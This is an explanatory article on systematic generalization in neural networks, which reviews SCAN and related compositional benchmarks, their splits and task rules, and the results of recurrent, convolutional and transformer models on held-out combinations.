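# What SCAN-style compositional benchmarks leave out

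## What systematic generalization is and how SCAN tests it

Systematic generalization is the ability to solve new problems by recombining known parts according to learned rules. A person who knows what "walk", "jump" and "walk twice" mean can carry out "jump twice" on first hearing it. Researchers have argued since the 1980s over whether artificial neural networks can do the same. Much of the recent evidence comes from SCAN, an artificial language of English-like commands ("jump left twice") that a network has to translate into lists of actions. The language is small enough that a researcher can list every command and choose which combinations to use in training and which to save for the test. Networks failed on some of these splits between training and test commands, and critics have since objected to the design.

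### Compositionality, systematicity and productivity

The argument was originally about the human mind. In the 1980s, many psychologists took up connectionism, which tries to explain thought using networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that such networks might describe how a brain carries out thought but could not serve as a theory of thought itself.

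Fodor and Pylyshyn started from the fact that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". (*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) retells the argument with Mary; the original sentence was "John loves the girl".) They called this property systematicity, and contrasted it with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist can memorize the foreign words for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because one can learn any entry in a phrase book without the rest. Native speakers don't have gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by saying that sentences have parts. The grammar allows a noun, a verb and a noun in that order, so anyone who knows that pattern and the words "John", "loves" and "Mary" can understand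 both sentences. They held that thoughts must have parts for the same reason. If a network has one unit for "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John", the two share no parts, so the network could have the first without the second.

Shared parts are not quite enough, since "John" and "loves" must also mean the same thing in both places. Fodor and Pylyshyn's version of the principle of compositionality is that a word contributes roughly the same meaning to every expression that contains it. Idioms are an exception, since knowing "kick" and "bucket" is little help with "kick the bucket". In the more usual version, the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on how the syntax combines them. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositionality decomposed* that this principle has no content without a theory of syntax and a theory of meaning. Without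 them, one can treat each sentence as a single part with its own meaning, so even the phrase book counts as compositional. An artificial language avoids the problem because its designer specifies both the grammar and the meanings.

Productivity is the ability to keep extending sentences without limit. A speaker can extend "John loves Mary" to "Bill knows that John loves Mary", then to "Sue thinks that Bill knows that John loves Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that this too was evidence that thoughts have parts, but they knew that connectionists denied that the ability is unlimited. Nobody understands endless sentences, and people stumble over even short ones like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore relied mainly on systematicity, which requires no claim about infinity.

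In machine learning, systematicity and productivity have narrower meanings, suited to testing. Systematicity is the ability to use known parts in new combinations, whatever their length. Productivity, which many papers call length generalization, is the ability to handle inputs or outputs longer or deeper than any in training. Hupkes and colleagues test the two separately.

A second shift in meaning affects how much a benchmark can settle. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic, while SCAN and its relatives measure behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four would produce perfect behaviour, but it would not explain why every one of these minds has all four sentences and none has just three. Fodor and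 Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically, since one can build a conventional computer out of network units. Vegner and colleagues draw the same distinction between systematic behaviour and systematic representations.

### Hadley's three levels

The behaviour is more impressive when the test sentences are newer. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, defined a three-level scale for this by comparing the positions a word occupies in the test with those it occupied in training.

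Weak systematicity, the lowest level, is the ability to process a new sentence in which every word appears in a position it already had in training. Vegner and colleagues give the example of a network trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" that then processes "Mary loves John". The training sentences already include Mary as a subject and John as an object.

Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences inside sentences. In Hadley's example, "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", a quasi-systematic network can process "Tom" at the end of the embedded clause only if "Tom" was the object of a simple sentence in the training data, such as "Jane saw Tom".

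Strong systematicity drops that condition. In an example from Phillips (1994), *Connectionism and Systematicity*, a network trained on sentences with "Mary" only as a subject must also handle "Mary" as an object, as in "John loves Mary". Hadley argued that people reach this level early in life. A child at the zoo who hears "this is an otter" may soon say "this otter is chasing the other one", though she has never heard "otter" used as a subject.

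Hadley used the scale to argue that earlier successes showed less than they seemed to. St. John and McClelland had trained a network on 1,750 of the 2,000 sentences in a toy language and tested it on the other 250, apparently chosen at random. The language had only ten nouns and ten verbs, so the training sentences almost certainly included every word in every position, and the test could not show generalization above the weak level. The same reasoning applies to any random split of a small language, including SCAN.

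Later work has defined stricter and looser versions of the top level. Hadley and Hayward (1995), in *Strong Semantic Systematicity from Unsupervised Connectionist Learning*, required that a significant fraction of the vocabulary be missing from some positions in training, and that the network handle both simple and embedded sentences. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) relaxes the level again, because its grammar has so few positions for each part of speech that the full requirement would leave too little data for a neural network.

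### The SCAN language

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) brought the old argument to sequence-to-sequence models, which were then taking over machine translation. These models read one sequence of symbols and write another. The version Lake and Baroni tested consists of two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. The encoder reads the command word by word and produces a list of numbers that represents all of it. The decoder starts from that list and writes one action at a time, using its previous action as input, until it produces an end marker. Some versions add attention, which lets the decoder use the encoder's states from every word and weight them differently at each step. Training adjusts the connections in both networks by comparing the output with the correct answer, without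 supplying any grammar.

SCAN is a simplified version of CommAI, an earlier set of navigation tasks. It has 13 input words and 6 output actions. Four of the words, "walk", "look", "run" and "jump", are verbs that each correspond to one action. The other words are "turn", "left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after". The other two actions are turning left (LTURN) and turning right (RTURN).

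The grammar has no recursion, meaning no type of phrase can contain another phrase of its own type. A command therefore has at most two parts, joined by "and" or "after", and each part can have at most one "twice" or "thrice". This makes the language finite and countable by hand. There are 34 basic phrases: the four bare verbs, 24 made from a verb and a direction (such as "jump left", "jump opposite left" and "jump around left"), and six with "turn". Each can stand alone or with "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102. A command is either one of these or an ordered pair with one of the two joining words, so the total number of commands is 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910.

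Lake and Baroni define the meaning of a command by a short set of rules. Double brackets stand for "the actions for", *u* is any of the four verbs, and *x* and *y* are any phrases that the grammar allows in that place:

- ⟦walk⟧ = WALK, and likewise for look, run and jump
- ⟦turn left⟧ = LTURN
- ⟦*u* left⟧ = LTURN ⟦*u*⟧
- ⟦*u* opposite left⟧ = LTURN LTURN ⟦*u*⟧
- ⟦*u* around left⟧ = LTURN ⟦*u*⟧ LTURN ⟦*u*⟧ LTURN ⟦*u*⟧ LTURN ⟦*u*⟧
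- ⟦*x* twice⟧ = ⟦*x*⟧ ⟦*x*⟧
- ⟦*x* thrice⟧ = ⟦*x*⟧ ⟦*x*⟧ ⟦*x*⟧
- ⟦*x* and *y*⟧ = ⟦*x*⟧ ⟦*y*⟧
- ⟦*x* after *y*⟧ = ⟦*y*⟧ ⟦*x*⟧

The rules for "right" are the same, with RTURN in place of LTURN. "Turn" is slightly irregular because it has no action apart from the turning itself, so "turn opposite left" is LTURN LTURN and "turn around left" is four LTURNs.

Take "jump opposite left after walk twice". The outermost word is "after", so its rule applies first and puts the second half in front:

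⟦jump opposite left after walk twice⟧ = ⟦walk twice⟧ ⟦jump opposite left⟧

The rule for "twice" turns the first piece into WALK WALK. The rule for "opposite left" turns the second into LTURN LTURN followed by ⟦jump⟧, which is JUMP. The answer is WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP.

Every command has one correct answer, and Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) count an output as correct in *Rearranging the Familiar* only if the entire sequence matches. The command specifies the actions and their order, which is one of the simplifications that Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) criticize in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*

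### What each split holds back

A split divides the commands into training and test examples. The sizes below come from the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library.

| Split | Training examples | Test examples | What training lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 16,728 | 4,182 | a random fifth of all commands |
| Length | 16,990 | 3,920 | every command that needs 24 or more actions |
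| Add-primitive, "jump" | 14,670 | 7,706 | every command that combines "jump" with other words |
| Add-primitive, "turn left" | 21,890 | 1,208 | every command that combines "turn left" with other words |
| "Around right" | 15,225 | 4,476 | "around right" after any of the four verbs |

The random split holds back individual commands rather than any particular kind of combination. A network may never have seen "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice", but it has seen both halves many times in other commands. Lake and Baroni repeated this test with much smaller training sets, down to 1 percent of the language, or about 210 commands.

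The length split divides commands by the number of actions they require. The training set contains all commands that require up to 22 actions, and the test set contains those that require 24 to 48 (no command requires exactly 23). Only the outputs get longer, since the longest commands have nine words in both sets. Even the four-word command "jump around left thrice" requires 24 actions. The test command "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" requires 25, and both of its halves occur in training, though never together.

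The cut at 22 actions also keeps some combinations of words out of training. Any verb except "turn" takes eight actions with "around left" or "around right", so adding "thrice" makes 24, and no training command can contain such a phrase. (The "turn" version takes only 12 and stays in.) Eight of the 102 phrases have this form, and 8 + 2 × (102² − 94²) = 3,144 commands contain at least one of them. These commands, four-fifths of the test set, therefore test a new combination of words as well as a longer output.

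The add-primitive splits come closest to the John and Mary argument. A primitive is a smallest unit of the task, here a basic command with its action. In the "jump" version the network sees "jump" alone, plus every command without that word, and must then carry out "jump twice", "jump opposite left and run twice" and the rest. Lake and Baroni repeated the lone command until it made up about a tenth of training, to make sure that the network knew it well. (These copies are why the "turn left" training set is larger than the whole language.)

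The "turn left" version holds back less than the "jump" version. It removes only commands that contain "turn left" as an unbroken phrase, so "turn opposite left" and "turn around left" stay in training. More importantly, LTURN is part of the answer to "walk left", "run around left" and thousands of other training commands, so it appears in many different contexts. In the "jump" version, JUMP appears in training only as the answer to a one-word command.

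Loula and colleagues thought that the "jump" split partly tested how well a network learns a new word from a single context. Their "around right" split uses only words that the network has learned well. Training includes "jump around left", "walk right" and "jump opposite right", but no verb followed by "around right". The network has to infer the missing phrase from the parallel between left and right, which holds throughout the language. They also dropped the 1,209 commands with "turn around right" from both the training and test sets, noting that "turn" follows a different rule from the other verbs. For comparison, they made an easier split that holds back only "jump around right", so training includes the other three verbs in that pattern.

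Vegner and colleagues suspect that the random split requires only weak systematicity on Hadley's scale. They place the length split at quasi-systematicity or higher. That placement is debatable, because Hadley defined quasi-systematicity by embedded sentences and SCAN has none. In their view, the "jump" split aims at strong systematicity without the recursion. The "around right" split arguably does too, if the place after "around" counts as a separate position, because "right" appears in training after verbs and after "opposite" but never after "around".

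## Reading the task rules: three simplifications

A split determines which combinations appear only in the test set, and the rules of the task determine how hard those combinations can be. Qi and colleagues argue that SCAN and similar tasks are simpler than they look in three respects: the parts hardly affect one another, many tests only require longer sequences, and the solution is already explicit in the input. Anyone can check this by reading the rules, without training a network. The description fits SCAN fairly well but some of its successors poorly.

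### Elemental composition

Lake and Baroni's rule for "and" in SCAN is ⟦*x* and *y*⟧ = ⟦*x*⟧ ⟦*y*⟧, so the translation of each half doesn't depend on the other. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP whether the second half is "walk twice" or "run around right". A learner who can translate both halves only has to write one translation after the other.

Compare a board of four numbered tiles, with 1 2 in the top row and 3 4 in the bottom row. One move shifts the top row a place to the left, and the tile that drops off the end comes back on the other side. Another move shifts the left column up in the same way. With a slash between the rows, the two possible orders give:

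- Row first: 1 2 / 3 4 → 2 1 / 3 4 → 3 1 / 2 4
- Column first: 1 2 / 3 4 → 3 2 / 1 4 → 2 3 / 1 4

Order matters in SCAN too, since "walk and jump" and "jump and walk" have different answers. But swapping those commands only swaps the two blocks of actions in the answer. On the board, the column move exchanges whichever tiles are in the column at that point, so it exchanges tiles 2 and 3 if the row move came first, and tiles 1 and 3 if it didn't.

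Moves like these are interacting actions, meaning their effects depend on order and state, so one can cancel, overwrite or hide another. Shifting the top row twice puts this small board back as it was, with no trace of either move. The SCAN command "turn left and turn right" ought to work the same way, since a person who obeys it ends up facing the original direction. But SCAN doesn't track direction, so the only correct answer is LTURN RTURN, and an empty answer would be wrong. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) traces this to SCAN's lack of a world for the actions to change.

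Qi and colleagues call composition without much interaction "elemental". They borrowed the word from research on how animals and people learn, where the opposite is "configural".

### Elemental and configural learning

Suppose an animal has learned that a light predicts food and that a tone predicts food. What will it expect when both come on together? In elemental theories each stimulus has a strength of its own, and the expectation for the pair is the sum. Byrom (2013), in *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning*, gives the formula for the best-known elemental theory, the Rescorla–Wagner model:

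V_AB = V_A + V_B

Here V_A, V_B and V_AB are the strengths of the light, the tone, and the two together. Byrom calls this kind of learning linear.

The sum fails on a task called negative patterning, in which food follows the light or the tone alone but never both together. If each strength is 1, the sum is 2, but the right answer is 0. People and many animals can learn the task, and Durrieu, Wystrach and colleagues (2020) report in *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations* that fruit flies can too. *Olfactory learning without the mushroom bodies*, a modelling study of the honeybee brain, explains that a network with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot solve this problem, which in logic is "one or the other but not both".

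One more term repairs the formula:

V_AB = V_A + V_B + I_AB

With I_AB = −2, the total is 0. This interaction term belongs to the pair rather than to the light or the tone alone. The psychologist John Pearce's configural theory goes further and treats the pair as a unit with its own association, separate from those of the light and the tone. Byrom finds considerable support for both theories, and evidence that people differ in which of these ways they learn.

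The same pair of formulas defines "linear" composition in general. If *y* is some number that describes the result of combining *a* and *b*, then:

- without interaction: *y*(*a*, *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *g*(*b*)
- with interaction: *y*(*a*, *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *g*(*b*) + *h*(*a*, *b*)

Composition is linear if *h* is zero and approximately linear if *h* is small. In SCAN, let *y* be the number of actions in the answer. When "and" joins two commands, *y* is the sum of their separate values, so *h* is zero. On the board, let *y* be the number of tiles out of place. One shift of the top row displaces two tiles. Two shifts displace none, whereas linear composition would give four, so *h* is −4.

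However, SCAN is linear only in the loose sense that its rules copy, repeat and reorder blocks of actions, and later rules don't change what is inside each block. The number of actions a word adds can still depend on the rest of the command. "Thrice" adds two actions to "jump" but 16 to "jump around left".

### What additive models can generalize

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, worked out what one class of learners can do with combinations they have never seen. These are kernel models, which keep a fixed internal representation of the input and learn only how to read an answer from it. They are much simpler than the networks in use today but approximate some of them, such as very wide networks, under certain conditions. A kernel model's answer to an input *x* is a weighted sum of the similarities between *x* and each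 training example *x*ᵢ:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ)

Training determines the weights *a*ᵢ. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity *K* depends only on how many components two inputs share. For example, a red circle is as similar to a red square as to a blue circle. A red circle and a blue square share no components, so *K* can take a different value for that pair.

With two components, the main result takes only a few lines. Let *k*₀ be the similarity of two inputs with nothing in common and *k*₁ that of two inputs with one shared component. Suppose that training included red things and circles but no red circle. Every training example then shares the colour, the shape or neither with the red circle, and none shares both. The answer for the red circle is therefore:

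*f*(red, circle) = *k*₀ Σ_all *a*ᵢ + (*k*₁ − *k*₀) Σ_red *a*ᵢ + (*k*₁ − *k*₀) Σ_circle *a*ᵢ

The first term is the same for every new pair, the next depends only on the colour, and the last depends only on the shape. So the answer for a new pair has the form *f*₁(red) + *f*₂(circle), with no interaction term. A pair that occurred in training gets an extra term, *f*₁₂, from its own example. That term can take whatever value the training answer requires, so the model can learn any training set, including negative patterning.

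Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that, for any number of components, the model's answer is the sum of one value for each component and one for each combination of components that occurred together in training. They call this conjunction-wise additivity.

An additive model therefore cannot solve some simple tasks. Suppose the task is to judge whether two items belong to the same hidden group, where A and B belong to one group and D and E to another. A learner who knows that two items each go with a third should infer that they go with each other. Now take four pairs that are all new: AB and DE, which match, and AE and DB, which don't. An additive model has to score the matching pairs higher. But the scores of AB and DE add up to *f*₁(A) + *f*₂(B) + *f*₁(D) + *f*₂(E), and so do the scores of AE and DB, so no choice of values can work. The model can solve ranking tasks, though they look similar.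 If A beats B and B beats C, it can infer that A beats C by giving each item a value and comparing the two.

These models can handle some interactions. In another task, the input has a context and two features, and the context determines which feature decides the answer. The test combines features in new pairs, but each feature has already occurred with each context in training. The model can therefore get new items right by storing a value for every context–feature pair and adding the two that apply. But it cannot supply the value of an interaction that was missing from training.

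Even a task that is additive through and through can go wrong. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained a model to add two numbers between −4 and 4, using only pairs in which at least one number was zero. The model fitted these perfectly and then got every other sum too small by the same factor:

*m* = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*)

*p* is the number of values that were combined with everything in training (here one, because only zero was), and *S* is each single component's share of the representation. With *S* = 0.4, the remaining 0.2 goes to the pair as a whole. The factor is then 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, so the model answers 4 for 3 + 3. The model has put part of each training answer into the pair term *f*₁₂, which doesn't help with a new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. They also describe a shortcut bias. In the hardest version of the context task, the context alone predicts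 the answer to two-thirds of the training items, and models that relied on the context got every test item wrong.

Ordinary image-recognition networks, trained on pictures of digits and objects, made similar errors. They compressed the sums and scored below chance on the hardest context task, so the theory is relevant beyond kernel models. It still does not cover SCAN, because it assumes a fixed number of components and a single number as the answer. Lippl and Stachenfeld also leave open that other ways of learning might escape the limits it describes. The theory is useful here for judging tasks. If a task is additive, a learner that cannot work out a new interaction can in principle get every new combination right, so a perfect score is not evidence of that ability.

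### Stated solutions, target states and unknown goals

The tile board also helps to separate three kinds of goal.

**The solution is stated.** The solver gets the board and the instruction "shift the top row left, then shift the left column up", and has to carry it out. Qi and colleagues call such goals action-explicit. SCAN commands are also action-explicit for a network that has learned what "around" and "after" mean.

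**The task gives the target state but not the actions.** For example, the solver must find moves that turn the board 1 2 / 3 4 into 3 1 / 2 4. If each move shifts a single row or column, this board has four different moves, because shifting two tiles in either direction gives the same result. Only one of the 16 two-move sequences reaches the target. Longer sequences can reach it too, so a fair grader has to run the moves and check the resulting board rather than compare the answer with a stored one.

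**The goal is unknown.** The solver gets the first board and some signal of success, as in a computer game without instructions. It has to find out what counts as winning before it can plan how to win.

Action-explicit tasks remove the search for a method, but the solver still has to carry out the method to get the answer, and the designer can make that as hard as they like. For example, the method for 487 × 36 is clear, but most people still need pencil and paper to work it out.

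### Longer sequences and new combinations

Productivity is separate from systematic generalization, because a longer sequence need not contain a new combination. Suppose a network has learned to shift the top row as many as 10 times when instructed, and is then told to shift it 20 times. The output is twice as long, but every move still follows the same move as in training. Conversely, SCAN's "jump" split tests new combinations as short as "jump twice". Qi and colleagues conclude that productivity is neither necessary for systematic generalization nor enough to measure it. The logic is sound, though an actual test can mix the two, as SCAN's length split does.

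### Five other benchmarks

Qi and colleagues group PCFG SET, COGS and HINT with SCAN, as tasks whose input provides the solution. They put gSCAN and ReaSCAN in a second group, grounded navigation, where the model must produce a route through a small world. They also use SCAN, PCFG SET, HINT and gSCAN to illustrate elemental composition. One item from each benchmark shows where these labels fit.

PCFG SET is an artificial language that Hupkes and colleagues built from ten operations on strings of letters. A typical item is:

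append swap F G H , repeat I J → H G F I J I J

"Swap" exchanges the first and last letters, which turns F G H into H G F. "Repeat" turns I J into I J I J, and "append" joins the two results. The input names every operation, so the solution is stated, but the operations interact because each one acts on the output of the one inside it. "Repeat swap A B" gives B A B A, while "swap repeat A B" gives B B A A. Two uses of "reverse" cancel out. "Remove_first" throws away the first of two strings, along with anything that earlier operations did to it. These effects define interacting actions, so "elemental" is the wrong word for this benchmark. In their test of systematicity, Hupkes and colleagues kept four pairs of operations out of training, including "swap repeat".

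COGS asks for the meaning of an English sentence in a logical notation. In Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, one item is:

A cat smiled → cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

This means that there is a cat, x₁, and a smiling event, x₂, and that the cat does the smiling. (The small numbers are the positions of the words, counting from zero.) The output contains no actions to execute, so "action-explicit" is a poor description. The wider phrase that Qi and colleagues also use, "solution-explicit", is better, because the sentence determines the logical form and the model has nothing to search for.

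Words in COGS mostly contribute the same thing to every sentence, but in three of the 21 kinds of test item, a small interaction with the verb changes what a noun contributes. In training, for example, a cobra helps a dog, so it is an agent, the one who acts. In the test sentence "The cobra froze", the cobra is a theme, the one to whom something happens, because "froze" assigns that role to its subject. With "smiled" instead, the cobra would again be an agent.

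HINT consists of pictures of handwritten sums. Li, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *A Minimalist Dataset for Systematic Generalization of Perception, Syntax, and Semantics*, show the model only the picture and the final whole number, so it has to learn the digits, the order of operations and the meaning of each operator together. Subtraction stops at zero and division rounds up:

5 − 3 − 5 × 2 → 0

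The first subtraction gives 2, the multiplication gives 10, and 2 − 10 counts as 0. The expression shows the steps, so HINT belongs with the solution-explicit tasks, and it is hard to see why it should count as elemental. If the last number were 9 instead of 2, the answer would still be 0, because 2 minus any larger number counts as 0. This also makes the rules harder to learn, since a training example with the answer 0 gives little information about the steps before it.

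gSCAN, the benchmark of Ruis and colleagues, pairs a SCAN-like command with a grid that contains an agent and several objects. Take the command "walk to the small circle cautiously", in which "cautiously" means looking both ways before each step. If the circle is two cells straight ahead, the agent has to do this:

L_turn R_turn R_turn L_turn walk L_turn R_turn R_turn L_turn walk

If the circle moves, the answer changes, although the command stays the same. The model also has to work out which circle is meant, since a circle of size 2 is "small" beside a bigger one and "large" beside a smaller one. The command describes a target state but not the route, so it is a target-state goal by the definitions above, and Qi and colleagues are right to keep gSCAN apart from SCAN. Their further point that the route usually follows directly once the model has found the object seems fair. The agent can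 go sideways first or up and down first, and Ruis and colleagues accept either at test. The actions do interact a little, because a heavy object moves one cell for every two pushes, so the effect of a push depends on whether another came just before it.

ReaSCAN makes the object harder to find. Wu, Kreiss and colleagues (2021), in *ReaSCAN*, noticed that one can scramble the words of a gSCAN command and still tell which object it means. They added relative clauses, as in this command:

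walk to the object that is in the same column as a blue cylinder and in the same row as a small red circle

The grid also contains decoys, such as an object in the right column but the wrong row. Swapping "blue" and "red" in the command may change which object it refers to. The answer is still just a route, such as "walk walk" if the object is two cells straight ahead. ReaSCAN's action sequences have the same distribution of lengths as gSCAN's. ReaSCAN adds composition to the description of the target, but it adds no interaction between the actions.

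| Benchmark | Do the parts hardly interact? | How many tests ask for longer or deeper items? | Does the input state the solution? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCAN | Yes | 1 of 5 splits | Yes |
| PCFG SET | No, operations change earlier outputs | 1 of 5 tests | Yes |
| COGS | Mostly, but verbs set the roles of nouns | 2 of 21 kinds of item | Yes, but it contains no actions |
| HINT | No, a later step can hide an earlier one | 2 of 5 test sets | Yes |
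| gSCAN | Mostly, apart from pushing and pulling | 1 of 8 systematic tests | No, but the route is easy once the target is found |
| ReaSCAN | Mostly, as in gSCAN | 2 of 7 compositional splits | No, but the route is easy once the target is found |

The complaint about productivity is the weakest of the three made about these datasets. All six test productivity, which supports the remark by Qi and colleagues that it is the one measure most tasks share, but it accounts for less than half of the tests in each. Several designers also took care to test it separately. Li and colleagues trained on sums with at most ten operators and no value above 100, then made separate test sets for sums with more operators, sums with larger values and sums with both. Kim and Linzen likewise separated deeper nesting from cases where a familiar word takes a new role.

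Each operation in PCFG SET and HINT follows one fixed rule, whatever string or number it receives, and Qi and colleagues could defend the "elemental" label on that basis. But shifting the left column of the tile board up is also one fixed rule that applies to whatever tiles are there, so the board would be elemental too and the contrast would disappear. The board and PCFG SET differ more clearly in their goals. "Swap repeat A B" specifies the operations and their order, so the solver can apply them one at a time without foreseeing how they will interact. A solver given only the strings A B and B B A A has to find the operations, and it helps a great deal to know what "swap" does to a string that "repeat" has just doubled.

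## Held-out combinations: where models fail

Neither interacting actions nor a difficult search can cause a network to fail on a new SCAN command. Many networks have still failed, though rarely on every split, and the differences between splits are more informative than any single score.

### "Turn left" and "jump"

Lake and Baroni (2018) tried 180 recurrent architectures, varying the type of unit, the number and size of the layers, and the use of attention, and trained each one five times. On the random split, the best architecture got 99.8% of the test commands right. The architecture that did best across all the experiments also worked well with much less training data. Trained on 1% of the commands, it got only about 5% of the rest right, but this rose to about 54% with 2% and about 93% with 4%.

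This is less surprising given that SCAN has only 102 phrases. Even the 2% training set contained every phrase in the test commands, an average of eight times each, so the network mostly had to join two phrases it had already seen.

The add-primitive splits gave very different results. Of 180 networks, the best on each split scored 90.3% on "turn left" and 1.2% on "jump". Because these networks were selected by their test scores, 90.3% may be slightly too high, but a poor choice of architecture is unlikely to explain the 1.2%.

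Lake and Baroni attribute the gap to the training outputs, where LTURN occurs in many contexts but JUMP occurs only as a complete answer. This means that in training JUMP always comes first and the end marker always follows it. In a typical run, the network got only two of the 7,706 test commands right, "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice", and both answers begin with a single JUMP.

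The encoder's representations fit this explanation. Lake and Baroni measured the cosine similarity between the lists of numbers that the encoder produced for different commands. The cosine is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The nearest neighbours of "run" were "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. "Run twice" was close to "look twice" (0.72), but the nearest neighbour of "jump twice" was "walk and walk", at 0.19. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so what it had learned about them did not extend to "jump".

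Lake and Baroni considered whether the network had too little evidence that "jump" was a verb like the others. Adding eight longer "jump" commands to the training set raised the score on the remaining ones to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. A learner that knew the rule for "twice" and that "jump" was a verb should have improved all at once.

Even when the network succeeded on "turn left", it did not seem to be using rules. In a typical run it made 45 errors, all on commands that joined plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another phrase. For example, it got "jump right and turn left" wrong, although it got "jump right and turn left twice" right.

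A small translation experiment produced the same kind of failure outside SCAN. Lake and Baroni trained a network on short English–French sentence pairs, including 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" (*je suis daxiste*). They then tested it on eight new sentences with "daxy", such as "he is daxy" and "you are not daxy", and it translated only one correctly. It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions during training.

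### "Around right"

In 2018, Loula and colleagues tested whether Lake and Baroni's best overall network failed only because it had to learn a new word. They left combinations of familiar words out of its training data.

| Commands missing from training | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| "jump around right" | 98.4% |
| any verb with "opposite right" | 47.6% |
| any verb directly before "right" | 23.5% |
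| any verb with "around right" | 2.5% |

The third row shows that length is not the whole explanation. The network failed on most commands containing "walk right", even though that phrase needs fewer actions than "walk opposite right", which was in the training set.

The first and last rows differ only in whether the network had seen "around right" with other verbs. When training included the phrase with just one other verb, in about 1,100 "look around right" commands, the network executed almost all the "jump around right" commands correctly. With only 64 "look around right" commands, it reached about 70%. The network could therefore move a known phrase from one verb to another but could not build the phrase from "around" and "right". Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models have a similar limit, though their theory does not cover SCAN.

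The errors were again odd. The network carried out "jump right after walk around right" correctly, but given only "walk around right", it turned left instead of right on one of the four turns.

### Convolutional networks and errors without a rule

Unlike a recurrent network, a convolutional network processes several neighbouring words together, and by 2019 such networks matched or beat recurrent ones at translation. Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, trained a standard convolutional network on SCAN without adapting its design. It scored 69.2% on "jump" and 56.7% on "around right", compared with 1.2% and 2.5% for the best recurrent networks of Lake, Baroni and Loula.

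Dessì and Baroni found that the network's errors were spread fairly evenly over all the command words. If it had learned some of SCAN's rules and missed others, such as learning "twice" but not "thrice", its errors would have clustered on commands with "thrice". The network got "jump left after walk" right, but for "jump left after run" it left out the jump. It got "run around right" right but stopped too early on "walk around right". SCAN's rules apply to "walk" and "run" in the same way, so a learner with the rules would get both commands of each pair right or both wrong.

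A score of 69% on "jump" therefore does not mean that the network had learned 69% of the rules. Dessì and Baroni concluded that a network can generalize a good deal without anything like rules, and that the line between matching patterns and composing symbols may be less sharp than people in the debate assume. Scores for the same architecture also varied with the random starting point of training, with a standard deviation of 8 to 10 percentage points.

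### Objects on a grid: gSCAN and ReaSCAN

gSCAN pairs each command with a grid world, so a model can fail by picking the wrong object or by picking the right one and producing the wrong actions. In 2020, Ruis and colleagues tested a recurrent network with a convolutional part for reading the grid. It scored 97.7% on a random split but failed seven of the eight systematic tests, including one that required longer routes. The table shows the other six failures beside the results that *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reports for a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

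| What training lacks | Baseline, 2020 | Transformer, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yellow squares described by colour | 55.0% | 99.9% |
| red squares as targets | 23.5% | 99.3% |
| circles of size 2 described as "small" | 35.0% | 99.0% |
| pushing squares of size 3 | 92.5% | 99.98% |
| targets to the south-west | 0% | 0% |
| "cautiously", apart from one example | 0% | 0% |
| "pull" together with "while spinning" | 22.7% | 22.2% |

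The first four rows mostly test whether a model can work out which object the command means and how heavy it is. The baseline's 35% on "small" circles was close to guessing. When a command also gave the colour, the grid always held two circles of that colour, and the baseline picked the right one about half the time. The transformer did much better because it could relate words to grid cells and grid cells to words. When Qiu and colleagues removed this two-way link, its score on yellow squares fell from 99.9% to 31.4%.

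The last three rows mostly test actions. In the "cautiously" test, the transformer's agent finished on the correct cell 98% of the time, and in the "while spinning" test 88% of the time, but it did not move in the required manner. The training set had more than 66,000 examples of "while spinning" and more than 68,000 of "pull", but none that combined the two. With a target to the south-west, the agent reached the correct row or the correct column in 78% of cases, but never both. Going south-west requires a pattern of turns that no training example contains. Adding a world made the task richer, but the remaining failures were still in combining known actions in new ways, much as in SCAN.

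The near-perfect scores also depended on which commands were tested and how much training data the model had. Qiu and colleagues added commands such as "walk to a blue square north of a red circle" and held back some of the directions. The two-way link lowered the model's accuracy on the two held-back directions from 86% and 87% to 59% and 50%. On most of the original tests, accuracy dropped significantly when the model had less than about 40% of the 360,000 training examples.

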